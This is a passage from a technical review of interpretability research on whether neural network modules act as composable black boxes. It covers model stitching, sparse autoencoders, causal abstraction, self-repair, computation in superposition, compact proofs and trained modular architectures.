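Both networks stay frozen, and training changes only the adapter. The adapter has to be simple, or it could compute what the lower module doesn't. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, therefore uses adapters with very low capacity, which are meant to align the two networks' activations without improving the model.

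Very simple adapters often work. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) cites several studies in which a rotation-like map, or a linear map plus a constant, was enough to connect corresponding layers. In its own experiments on pairs of image classifiers with the same design, the paper's method often found a working map from 1,024 samples without using information about which activations in one network corresponded to which in the other.

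A combined network can succeed even when its upper layers receive something other than their normal input. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) fed the output of late layers in one small image network into much earlier layers of another, and still got high accuracy. The researchers suspect that the adapter finds some other input that leads to similar results. A late layer may already have nearly identified the object, in which case the adapter only needs to pass that answer through the remaining layers.

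This risk depends on how the experimenter trains the adapter. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares adapters trained on the final task with adapters fitted by least squares to reproduce the receiving network's usual activations. The least-squares fit doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right, so the adapter can't learn a trick for producing the right answer.

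*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applies stitching to language models, connecting models of different sizes from the same family. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, still worked after the stitch carried them from one model to the other. This suggests that some directions have the same function in both models, though the models shared a tokenizer and came from the same developers.

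Connecting models from different families may take a more powerful adapter. The one in *NinaXander* (2026) has 268.5 million weights and is not purely linear. That is 1.9 per cent of the size of the two models it joins, but more than four times the size of the whole transformer that Mondorf and colleagues trained to edit strings. An adapter this large could perform a substantial part of a task by itself.

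Even with a simple adapter, stitching is an imprecise test of one module because it replaces every layer below the cut. An adapter trained on the task also learns to pass on whatever information the upper layers use, including by-products of the lower layers' computation. And if two networks trained on the same data have learned the same method, as they may have, stitching them doesn't test whether the upper layers can use a lower module that works differently.

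### A replacement that people can read

The third kind of substitute is one that researchers build to be understandable. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, which researchers then try to label. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write this as

c = e + Σ β_i v_i

where c is the layer's output, the v_i are the labelled directions, the β_i are their strengths, and e is the error, which is everything the labelled directions miss.

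The swap tests whether higher layers need anything beyond the labelled directions only if the experimenter passes on the sum without e. Adding e back in gives the higher layers exactly c, so the swap no longer tests anything.

A small error can still matter a great deal. If a layer outputs (10, 1) and the replacement gives (10, 0), the replacement captures 99 per cent of the squared length, but a higher module that uses only the second number loses its entire input. Measuring how dropping the error e changes the network's answers is therefore more informative than measuring the size of e. A useful baseline is the change caused by dropping an equally long piece of the output in a random direction.

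A sparse autoencoder leaves the lower module running and only rewrites its output, whereas a transcoder can replace a whole feed-forward block. Olah warned that a transcoder may use a different method from the block's. That is a serious fault in an explanation of the block, but it is what the experimenter wants in a black-box test. The drawback is that a transcoder learns to imitate the block's whole output, so if it succeeds, the higher layers still receive the by-products.

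Researchers are still far from replacing a whole language model this way. Braun and colleagues' decomposition made their small model worse at predicting text, but it replaced everything at once, so we can't infer much from it about how well any single module could be replaced.

### A flexible enough map fits any program

The main objection to causal abstraction concerns the function that translates activations into the program's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this can be any reversible function, then any program can count as an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

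- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the program's steps.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The digit example shows how this is possible. Suppose a network never computes a + b separately. A reversible map φ turns its activations into two parts, labelled S and "the rest". The experimenter combines S from (4, 5, 6) with the rest from (1, 2, 3), then applies the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations.

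No ordinary input produces that combination, so φ can map it to any activations that are not already taken, including some that make the network output 12. By the second assumption, the activations identify both inputs, so φ has enough information to compute that the answer should be 12. The swap then succeeds, but φ has done the addition.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They tested a small network on the task of comparing two pairs. With linear maps, the network's activations matched the expected program well in the early layers but much less well in the third. When they used flexible non-linear maps instead, the fit was almost perfect in every layer, and even networks with random weights reached an IIA above 80 per cent.

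They then used Pythia language models and the task of working out who received something from whom. The program first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task, but untrained models of every size matched the program perfectly. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer map its IIA was almost perfect from the start.

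This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated form. But a perfect score is uninformative if any map is allowed, and there is no accepted rule for how much flexibility is too much.

### Simple maps and new inputs

One reply is that restricting the map to linear functions loses little. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable that a large pretrained language model uses and stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store some variables that way. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps' scores also followed the 410-million-weight model's ability much more closely than flexible maps' scores did. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too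 may have learned part of the task.

Another reply is to test the map on new material. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map with one set of names and tested it with another, its IIA was low. A map that had found the variable the model uses should have worked with any names. Testing with new names is more convincing than testing on an ordinary held-out set, because the flexible maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

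An untrained network is a good control for both replies. If a map of the same complexity scores equally well on random weights, the score on the trained network is not evidence of anything training produced.

However, a simple map can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a linear trick that joins two unrelated directions. Consider a model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but doesn't use this to choose between "is" and "are". Another direction does control the verb. Write the activations as (gender, verb), with −2 for male, 2 for female, negative verb values for "is" and positive ones for "are":

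1. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Both lead to "is".
2. The difference between them is (4, 0).
3. The experimenter swaps only along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise equally. The part of the difference that lies along it is (2, 2).
4. Adding this to the man's activations gives (0, 1), and the model now says "are".

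The diagonal transferred a signal from one direction to the other, so the swap wrongly makes it look as if the model chooses verbs by the subject's gender. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can transfer a signal this way whenever the two directions are distinct and separate the inputs clearly enough.

They then found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. Researchers had suspected that the model stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with that of 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Pure rotations could not isolate such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions could.

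Three further results suggest that the two-dimensional carry signal was not the model's own carry variable. First, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In a genuine case, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, the two directions lined up. Second, the researchers could use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten. Third, removing the two dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, not much more than removing random dimensions did.

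### When the rest of the network compensates

The last of those results is less conclusive than it looks, as the researchers acknowledge, because a network can make up for a missing part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers in a language model one at a time and found that another layer compensated. This compensation, known as self-repair, occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have taught it to cope with losses. They also found that late feed-forward layers reduce the score of the word the model currently favours.

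One can measure how much a particular head u repairs when a set of heads S is missing. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) the measure is

repair(u | S) = m(S removed) − m(S removed, u held at its normal output)

where m is the network's performance. If performance falls from 4 to 3 when S is removed, and to 1 when u also can't respond, then u repaired 2.

Self-repair can make a failed swap look successful. If an experimenter installs a faulty antonym module and a backup supplies the right antonym, the Spanish answer will still be correct, whether or not the translation module can use the replacement. The experimenter can prevent this by holding the other components at their normal outputs.

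Self-repair may also count against the black-box claim, depending on what triggers it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup mechanism switches on. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect. Other components always counteract the core. When an experimenter weakens the core, these components counteract it less, which looks like repair.

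They describe each component's contribution to the right answer as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 when it is neutral between true and false, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Take a component with own = 1 and γ = −3. It contributes −2 in normal use, 1 when the core is neutral and 4 when the core is reversed. Its behaviour follows the same rule throughout.

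Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. These proportions may not be typical, because the results come from one task and the researchers had picked components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth.

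The same analysis gives another reason why setting an activation to zero can mislead. Suppose a core neuron's value is 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The neutral point is 4, so zero is further from neutral than the "false" value is, and corresponds to λ = −2. An experimenter who sets the activation to zero to remove the signal has instead reversed it and doubled its size.

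If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair is compatible with black-box use, because the compensating parts respond to the core's output by a fixed rule and would respond the same way to any module that produced that output. But a replacement must match the strength of the core's output as well as its meaning.

Other results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten information-retrieving heads from a Pythia model, one after another. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stop doing so, as a fixed opposing force would, while backup heads contribute more. But cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads does not produce the backup response. The backup heads must be reacting to something that reaches them by another route, and a replacement module might not reproduce it.

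Patrawala and colleagues found a related effect in normal operation. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes supplied part of it. They suggest that a layer writes several candidates and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, though they didn't test this directly. If they are right, a layer's output isn't a finished result like a function's return value, and the best place to swap a module's answer may be a layer or two later.

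### Inputs from a new caller

Programmers want black boxes so that they can use a function in places its author never thought of. Swap tests give limited evidence that a network allows this, because an interchange intervention supplies only values that the lower module produces for some input. In the digit network, S ranges from 0 to 18, so even if every swap succeeds, the tests don't show what the upper part would do if a new module sent it 25. Geiger and colleagues' method for building an alignment doesn't define how to translate activations that the lower module never produces.

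Familiar values can also appear in new combinations. The network that takes half its sum from L and half from a and b works perfectly as long as L equals a + b. If a new caller put 9 in L while a and b were 1 and 2, the network would give the wrong total. The first swap exposes this fault, but swaps that keep the sum the same would not.

A substitute may also match the original only on the inputs used to build it. For example, a table of antonyms for common adjectives can work perfectly for those words but fails on rare ones. Similarly, Zhang and Chen's Baton models learned to use an unfamiliar format, but only for entities they had trained on. An error too small to matter in one swap may also matter when a caller uses the module many times in a row, because noise can accumulate.

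*Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) takes an adapter that converts speech into input vectors for one language model and adds a linear bridge to connect it to a second model. These vectors don't correspond to words in the vocabulary, so a bridge that handles ordinary word vectors may not have been trained on anything like them. Training the bridge on the speech adapter's own outputs solved the problem for the best pair of models. The second model's two reported word error rates were 3.22 and 7.53 per cent, compared with 3.24 and 8.02 per cent for the first.

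The transfer was worse when the receiving model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose vectors have fewer dimensions. An adapter's error rate rose from 4.49 per cent on its original model, Gemma 2, to 9.04 per cent when the bridge connected it to Qwen. An adapter trained directly for Qwen had an error rate of 7.14 per cent, so the receiving model accounts for more of the increase than the bridge does. Even the successful bridge was trained on the kind of vectors it later carried, and according to the paper's subtitle, linear bridges connect frozen models "Within, Not Outside, Their Training Subspaces".

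## Measuring interference between modules that share neurons

A network that learns more modules than it has room for must let them overlap. In superposition, it stores or computes more features or circuits than it has neurons. Each one uses a combination of neurons, and those neurons also belong to other combinations. Most inputs need only a few modules, so the overlap often does little harm. But if an antonym module shares neurons with a module for chess openings, a sentence about chess may weakly activate the antonym module, and a request for an antonym in that sentence may return *authentic* mixed with some output from the chess module.

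This is a problem for black-box abstraction because the translation module's input then depends on which unrelated modules are active. Wei and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they merged vowel circuits. The antonym module can be right on average and still fail on certain prompts, and a swap test on a few prompts may miss those failures.

The average error rate across modules can be very low even when most inputs cause at least one error. Suppose 10,000 modules each give a wrong output on one input in 10,000, independently. The average error rate is 0.01 per cent, but about 63 per cent of inputs have at least one wrong output. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) mentions a much more extreme case, in which a layer can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs.

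### Packing circuits into a shared layer

To estimate how much noise the overlap causes, researchers have worked out how to pack many small networks into a larger one by choosing its weights. Apollo Research published a general scheme for this in 2024. A commenter calculated that its noise would grow too much from layer to layer. According to a note now on the post, some of the mathematics was wrong, but the main conclusions hold up fairly well. The formulas below come from a 2025 construction that corrects the errors.

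It puts T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into a network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than T × d, so some circuits must share neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input, and the rest should output zero.

Suppose D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 5. Only D/d = 1,000 circuits fit without overlap. To fit 10,000, one can do the following in each layer:

1. Divide the layer into ten groups of 1,000 neurons, one group for each of a small circuit's ten neurons.
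2. Copy each circuit neuron's value onto S neurons in its group, say ten.
3. Choose these so that two circuits never have more than one neuron in common in any group.
4. To read a circuit neuron, average its ten copies.

Eleven copies would be impossible. A group of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs, and step 3 means that no two circuits can use the same pair. With eleven copies, each circuit would use 55 pairs, and all the circuits together would use 550,000. Ten copies would need only 450,000, although known methods of choosing the neurons may not achieve even ten.

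### Why the largest errors start in layer 2

If an active circuit has the value 1 and shares one neuron with an idle circuit, the idle circuit's average is 0.1 instead of 0, and this difference is the overlap error. The probability that two circuits share a neuron in a given group is about 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.1. With five active circuits, the mean squared error is 5 × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.005, and the typical error is its square root, about 0.07. The general formula for the typical error is √(zd/D).

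The number of copies drops out of this formula because extra copies make overlaps weaker but more common. Extra copies still lower the worst-case reading, which is z/S. An idle circuit that shared a neuron with all five active circuits would have a reading of 0.5.

The second kind of error, propagation error, comes from the idle circuits. Their activations should be zero, but their weights are still there. When an idle circuit picks up a false 0.07, its weights process this like any other input and write the result into the next layer, partly onto neurons that active circuits are using. Each contribution is tiny, but there are almost 10,000 idle circuits. The mean squared error in an active circuit is roughly

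T × (zd/D) × (d/D) = zTd²/D²

so the typical error is of order √(zTd²/D²), or 0.22 in the example.

This error can't occur in layer 1, because the designer can place the inputs exactly where the circuits need them and no false signals exist yet. Layer 1 produces the first false signals in idle circuits, and these can first return to active circuits in layer 2. After that, noise in the active circuits accumulates with depth. The formula for layer l is √((l − 1)zTd²/D²), which gives 0.45 in layer 5. A toy network with only one layer can't exhibit this error.

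The largest error over all circuits and inputs is of order √(z²Td² log T / D²). Requiring it to be smaller than the signal gives a capacity of order

D² / (z²d²)

up to logarithms, or 40,000 circuits in the example. The formulas give these errors in layer 2, for a signal of size 1:

| Circuits | Typical error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 40,000 | 0.45 | 3.3 |

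All these formulas ignore constant factors, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but the logarithm still makes a large difference. With 10,000 circuits, the worst error is already larger than the signal. The two are equal at about 4,700 circuits, nearly five times as many as would fit without overlap but far fewer than 40,000.

A layer can hold many more features if later layers don't compute with them. In that case, the number grows exponentially with the layer's width. Computing with features needs weights, and the large network has to hold every small circuit's weights in some form. In the example, the large network has 100 million weights between each pair of neighbouring layers, and each small circuit needs 100 of its own.

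These estimates are for circuits that run in parallel. Apollo Research pointed out that one could also chain circuits, with later ones taking earlier ones' outputs as inputs. But the capacity result may not carry over directly to circuits that interact, so it is only a rough guide to networks whose modules use each other's outputs.

### A hand-built network and its seizures

The construction works only if idle circuits don't respond to small false signals. The ReLU function helps, because a little noise won't switch on an idle neuron whose input is far enough below zero. Without any suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. In the example, that factor is 3.2, so the noise would become about 100 times larger in four layers.

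Researchers tested the corrected construction by setting a network's weights by hand. Each small circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in every layer, but only if a switch, α, is on. The switch should be 1 in active circuits and 0 in idle ones, and every layer recalculates it:

new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

Values up to 0.25 become exactly 0, and values of 0.75 or more become exactly 1. A simpler rule, ReLU(2α − 1), also keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, but it doubles any error in an active switch. A switch that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0, which turns the circuit off.

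The test network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons each, about twice as many as fit without overlap. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for four of the five rotations, and every circuit did so for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

A network of this size should hold tens of thousands of circuits when only one is active, according to the capacity formula. The error formulas were mostly accurate while errors were small. But once the error in an idle switch passed 0.25, the switch no longer removed it. The circuit then began to turn on, which let noise through more neurons and turned on more circuits, a chain reaction the researchers call a seizure.

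The framework reportedly works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. In the test network, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that fit without overlap. If the same limit applied to the larger example, it would allow 4,000 circuits, four times the number that fit without overlap. Wider networks may therefore benefit more, but the capacity formula doesn't give the number of circuits that will work.

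The test also shows that errors are easier to remove from some signals than from others. A switch has only two proper values, so a layer can round it to the nearer one. The rotating vector can point in any direction, so a slightly wrong direction is still valid and a later layer cannot detect the error. In this design, errors in an active circuit's vector therefore pass from layer to layer.

### Restoring exact values

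Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, stop noise from building up by using only features that are either on or off. Their simplest task is to rearrange m features that a network stores in n neurons, where n is much smaller than m. One step goes as follows:

1. Estimate all m features from the n neurons, rearrange them, and compress the result back into n neurons. One can multiply the matrices for these operations together in advance, so the running network never needs a layer of width m.
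2. Each neuron now has the right value plus noise, which is very likely to be below 1/4 if n is large enough.
3. A few further layers apply a threshold, turning values below 1/2 into 0 and values near 1 into 1.

The next step starts from exact values again, so the network can be any depth. A false signal of 0.07 disappears before any idle circuit can pass it on.

This works only if all the features are Boolean and very few are active at once. With v active features, the required size grows by a factor of about v2ᵛ log m. Adler and Shavit also prove that for tasks of this kind, a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whatever its design. Like the capacity formula above, this limit grows roughly with the square of the width.

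Another construction, from Hänni, Mendel and colleagues' *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), reduces interference instead of removing it. It alternates layers that compute with layers that only shrink the interference. A network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the circuit is very deep. Without the layers that shrink interference, the error could grow exponentially.

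They also explain why a feature that a researcher can read may be no use to the next module. Suppose some threshold separates all the inputs where a feature is on from all those where it is off. The gap between the two groups may be arbitrarily small, and then even another layer may be unable to compute whether two such features are both on. Hänni and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, that a linear readout r of the activations a(x) must satisfy

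|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x, where f(x) is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. A small enough ε leaves a clear gap, so the next layer can work with the feature.

Being able to read a combination such as "A and B" from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. A wide enough layer with random weights provably makes this combination readable for every pair of inputs, even though nothing has trained the network to need any of them.

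For a black box to work in a long chain of calls, something has to remove noise along the way. The lower module could round its output, or the higher module could ignore small deviations in its input. Digital circuits similarly restore each voltage to a clear 0 or 1. A language model also rounds its result when it writes an intermediate answer as a word, because slight noise in the activations doesn't change the word. Within a single pass, a module that returns one of a limited set of words could have its output cleaned in a similar way. If a module returns a continuous quantity, such as an angle, the higher module would need to tolerate errors.

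### Signs of shared computation in trained networks

In all the results so far, people chose the weights or proved that suitable weights exist. It is less clear what ordinary training produces.

A well-known toy model with 50 neurons seemed to show a trained network computing in superposition. It had to apply the ReLU function separately to 100 inputs, few of which were active at a time, and it did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of the model's design. A path around the neurons mixed small amounts of the inputs together, and the network did better by using its neurons to adjust for the mixture.

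When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. It also disappeared immediately when they continued training a network without the mixing it had originally been trained with. So the original result was probably not evidence that the network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons.

A small change to the training did produce such a network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the model on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, which penalises a few large errors much more heavily than many small ones. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, whereas with squared errors it learned only half of them. Its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the best alternative without superposition.

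Each input activates a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. The researchers moved the activations that one input produced onto the neurons of another input's code. For every pair of codes of equal length, the strongest output was the one for the second input. So the output layer identifies an input by which neurons are active, much as the hand-built construction does.

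The network limits interference by making all its outputs too small. Shrinking an active output also shrinks what leaks into the idle ones, but it makes the active value slightly wrong, and a module further up would have to allow for that. This network has only one layer, so it has no propagation error, which is the main problem in deeper constructions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn to correct such errors.

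In a preliminary experiment with other one-layer networks, training didn't confine each circuit to a few neurons when the inputs were clean, but it did when the experimenter added noise to imitate what a later layer would receive. The theory would predict this, because using fewer neurons per circuit leaves fewer places for noise to enter.

The evidence for language models is indirect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the residual stream in an early layer and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small disturbances had almost no effect. The researchers then measured how large a disturbance had to be to have a substantial effect, for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, and for mixtures of two concepts.

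If a network cleans its signals, it should let real features through and suppress arbitrary mixtures. Let a and b be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, each as a fraction of the amount that has a substantial effect by itself. The researchers fitted the boundary with

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

When p is 2, only the overall size of the disturbance matters. When p is above 2, a mixture of directions has to be larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. The median p was 2.30 for pairs of concepts in Gemma-2-9B, and close to 2 for random directions. Five other models also had values above 2 for concepts.

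The effect is small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be about 5 per cent larger than a pure direction. In a toy network that is known to correct errors, p was between 3 and 3.4, so the mixture had to be 12 to 15 per cent larger. The difference may arise because the researchers had only approximate directions for the language models' features. When they deliberately used slightly wrong directions in the toy network, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

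Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations. The models may have learned to be robust, or may pull unusual activations back towards their normal range. In either case, the experiment doesn't measure whether any particular module receives a clean enough input from another.

To measure interference, an investigator could keep a module's input fixed, vary which unrelated modules are active, and record how much the module's output changes. The investigator should take the measurement at least two layers after the overlap begins, and should hold backup components at their normal outputs so that self-repair doesn't hide the interference.

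Interference may also be milder in language models than the constructions suggest, because the models may contain fewer independent circuits. For example, questions about the Eiffel Tower's location and France's capital have the same answer, so one group of neurons could produce *Paris* for both. Very early results from splitting GPT-2 Small's weights into simple pieces suggest that its layers rarely have more pieces than neurons. If larger models are similar, they are far below the theoretical capacity.

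### Small errors that a proof can't contain

It can be hard to show that the errors in a network must stay small, even when they do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of the parts of small transformers to try to prove that the models work. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models do this with one attention head, which attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

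There are 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. A shorter proof has to reason about the parts, and must assume the worst about anything it doesn't explain. Braun and colleagues' adversarial test of unimportant pieces had a similar aim. These are four of the proof methods:

| Method | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
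| Use the separate paths through the model | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also bound more of the parts separately | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without the correction described below | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row. Only the guarantee gets weaker.

Some of the loss comes from treating two parts separately when they depend on the same variable. Suppose one module adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. Together they always contribute 0. But if a proof treats them separately, the first could contribute as little as 0 and the second as little as −10, so the proof guarantees only a total of at least −10. The correction in the table reduces this loss by moving the shared variable's average effect from one part to the other before taking the minimum, which alone doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

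Errors with no recognisable pattern are harder to handle. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one simple pattern in the result is about 620 times stronger than the next, so a proof might replace each original matrix with its own main pattern and treat what is left as a small error. But if the proof assumes that these leftovers combine in the most harmful way, its limit on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and it guarantees practically nothing about accuracy. In the trained models the leftovers don't combine that way, but the researchers found no explanation for this that was shorter than multiplying out the matrices.

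Gross and colleagues suspect that no such explanation exists for many networks, which would limit the usefulness of black-box descriptions. A programmer can check each function separately and then rely on it to behave as specified. In a trained network, researchers might show that every module is accurate to within a few per cent and still be unable to show that a long chain of them works, even if it does. Modules that restore exact values would solve this problem, because the error bound would reset to zero after each call. For other modules, Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees.

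## Designing and training networks whose modules combine

The builder of a network can decide in advance on the boundaries between modules and what passes across them. That gives clean interfaces, but the builder has to know or discover how to connect the modules. The alternative is to train an ordinary network on tasks that reward combining skills, and hope that it learns to combine them. Researchers disagree about when this works.

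### Modules that call each other by design

In *Neural Module Networks*, Andreas and colleagues (2016) assembled a different network for each question about a picture. For "What colour is the tie?", the system parses the question and connects two modules. The first outputs a map of where the tie is, and the second uses the map and the picture to name a colour. The same colour module can answer questions about cars or hats. The modules train together on questions and final answers, and each learns its function from where the parser places it. The map is a narrow interface, but joint training doesn't guarantee that it carries only the tie's position.

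Neural programmer-interpreters, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2016, make the calls themselves part of what the network learns. A single recurrent network, the core, runs every program. Each program is a vector in a memory, and the core reads this vector to know which program it is running. To add 48 and 37 on a scratchpad, it works like this:

1. The addition program calls a program that adds one column. This writes 5 and calls another program, which carries the 1.
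2. The addition program calls a program that moves one column to the left.
3. It calls the one-column program again, which adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 and writes 8.
4. It finds no more digits and stops.

A called program starts with a blank internal state, and the caller resumes from its own saved state when that program finishes. Results pass through the scratchpad, so the caller has no access to the activations that produced them. This is close to a function call in software, but the network has to train on full records of which program calls which.

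Even so, these networks often failed on inputs much longer than those in training. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, fixed this by training programs to call themselves. The addition program handles one column and then calls itself on the remaining columns. Every call starts with a blank state, so the network processes the hundredth column the same way as the first. The researchers could therefore prove that a trained network would work on inputs of any length by checking a finite set of cases. The blank state also keeps errors in the activations from building up between calls.

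### When nobody knows the wiring

Good modules may generalise poorly if they are arranged in the wrong way. In *Systematic Generalization* (2019), Bahdanau and colleagues asked networks whether one character was, for example, to the left of another in a picture. They trained on some pairs of characters and tested on others. One modular network had a tree layout, in which two modules each found one character and a third compared their results. It was almost perfect even when each character had appeared with only one partner in training. A network with its modules in a chain did much worse. When networks had to learn the layout, or which words each module should respond to, they often learned arrangements that didn't generalise.

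In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated data from known rules so they could build an ideal network with one module per rule. This network did better than an undivided one, especially when there were many rules. But when ordinary training determined which module handled each example, some modules went largely unused and others handled several rules, so the network lost much of the potential benefit.

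Schug and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, worked out when data alone can reveal the modules. They assume that the data come from a network that builds each task from a weighted sum of module matrices, as in Redhardt and colleagues' tasks. A second network of the same form that learns the training tasks perfectly will recover the modules, up to linear mixtures of them, if three main conditions hold:

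- The training tasks involve every module, with enough variety to tell the modules apart.
- One can't divide the modules into two groups that never occur in the same task.
- The learning network has no more hidden neurons than it needs.

If some training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, others combine 3 and 4, and none mixes the pairs, the network could learn them all while representing the pairs in incompatible ways. It could then fail on a task that needs 1 and 3. Adding one training task that combines 2 and 3 connects the pairs, so the number of training tasks doesn't have to grow with the number of possible combinations. Redhardt and colleagues' plain networks needed similar connections. Both studies, though, combine modules by adding them, and no module passes its result to another.

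An earlier design does have modules that use each other's results. *Provable Hierarchical Lifelong Learning with a Sketch-based Modular Architecture* (Deng, Fryer and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that receives a stream of examples from N tasks. Some tasks are simple, and others apply a simple function to the answers of up to d other tasks. The system first learns the simple tasks and freezes those modules. For each remaining task, it trains a candidate module on the outputs of every small group of frozen modules and keeps a candidate that is accurate enough.

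The researchers prove that this finds the hierarchy, provided that the basic training method tolerates some wrong labels. The search is expensive, however. The number of training updates grows in proportion to N^(1+d), while the number of examples grows only in proportion to N. With 100 tasks that each depend on up to two others, that is roughly 10,000 updates per example. The permitted error also grows with each level of the hierarchy:

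ε_L = (2dC)^L ε

Here ε is the error allowed at the lowest level and C is a constant that depends on the training method. If d is 2 and C is only 1, the error allowed three levels up is 64ε.

In experiments, the design learned some tasks that standard training could not. But in the setting of the proof, every module ultimately works from the same original input. A module can use another's output, but it can't call that module on a new input, whereas the addition program calls itself on the remaining columns.

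### Can reinforcement learning teach composition?

A builder who doesn't know the right wiring may prefer to train an ordinary language model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most of the studies below use versions of a method called GRPO, which scores attempt i against the others at the same problem:

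A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

The reward r_i is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In all these studies the model writes out its reasoning, so the results don't show whether modules call each other within a single pass through the network.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning teaches composition. The researchers gave 25 string functions meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters. Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights first learned each function separately from worked solutions. The researchers then divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on combinations of functions from one set and tested it on combinations from the other.

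| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also reached about 15 per cent on four nested functions. It must have learned something general about nesting, because the test functions never appeared in the combinations it practised.

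The kinds of errors changed too. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. Before this training, more than half ignored the nesting and over a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored it, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

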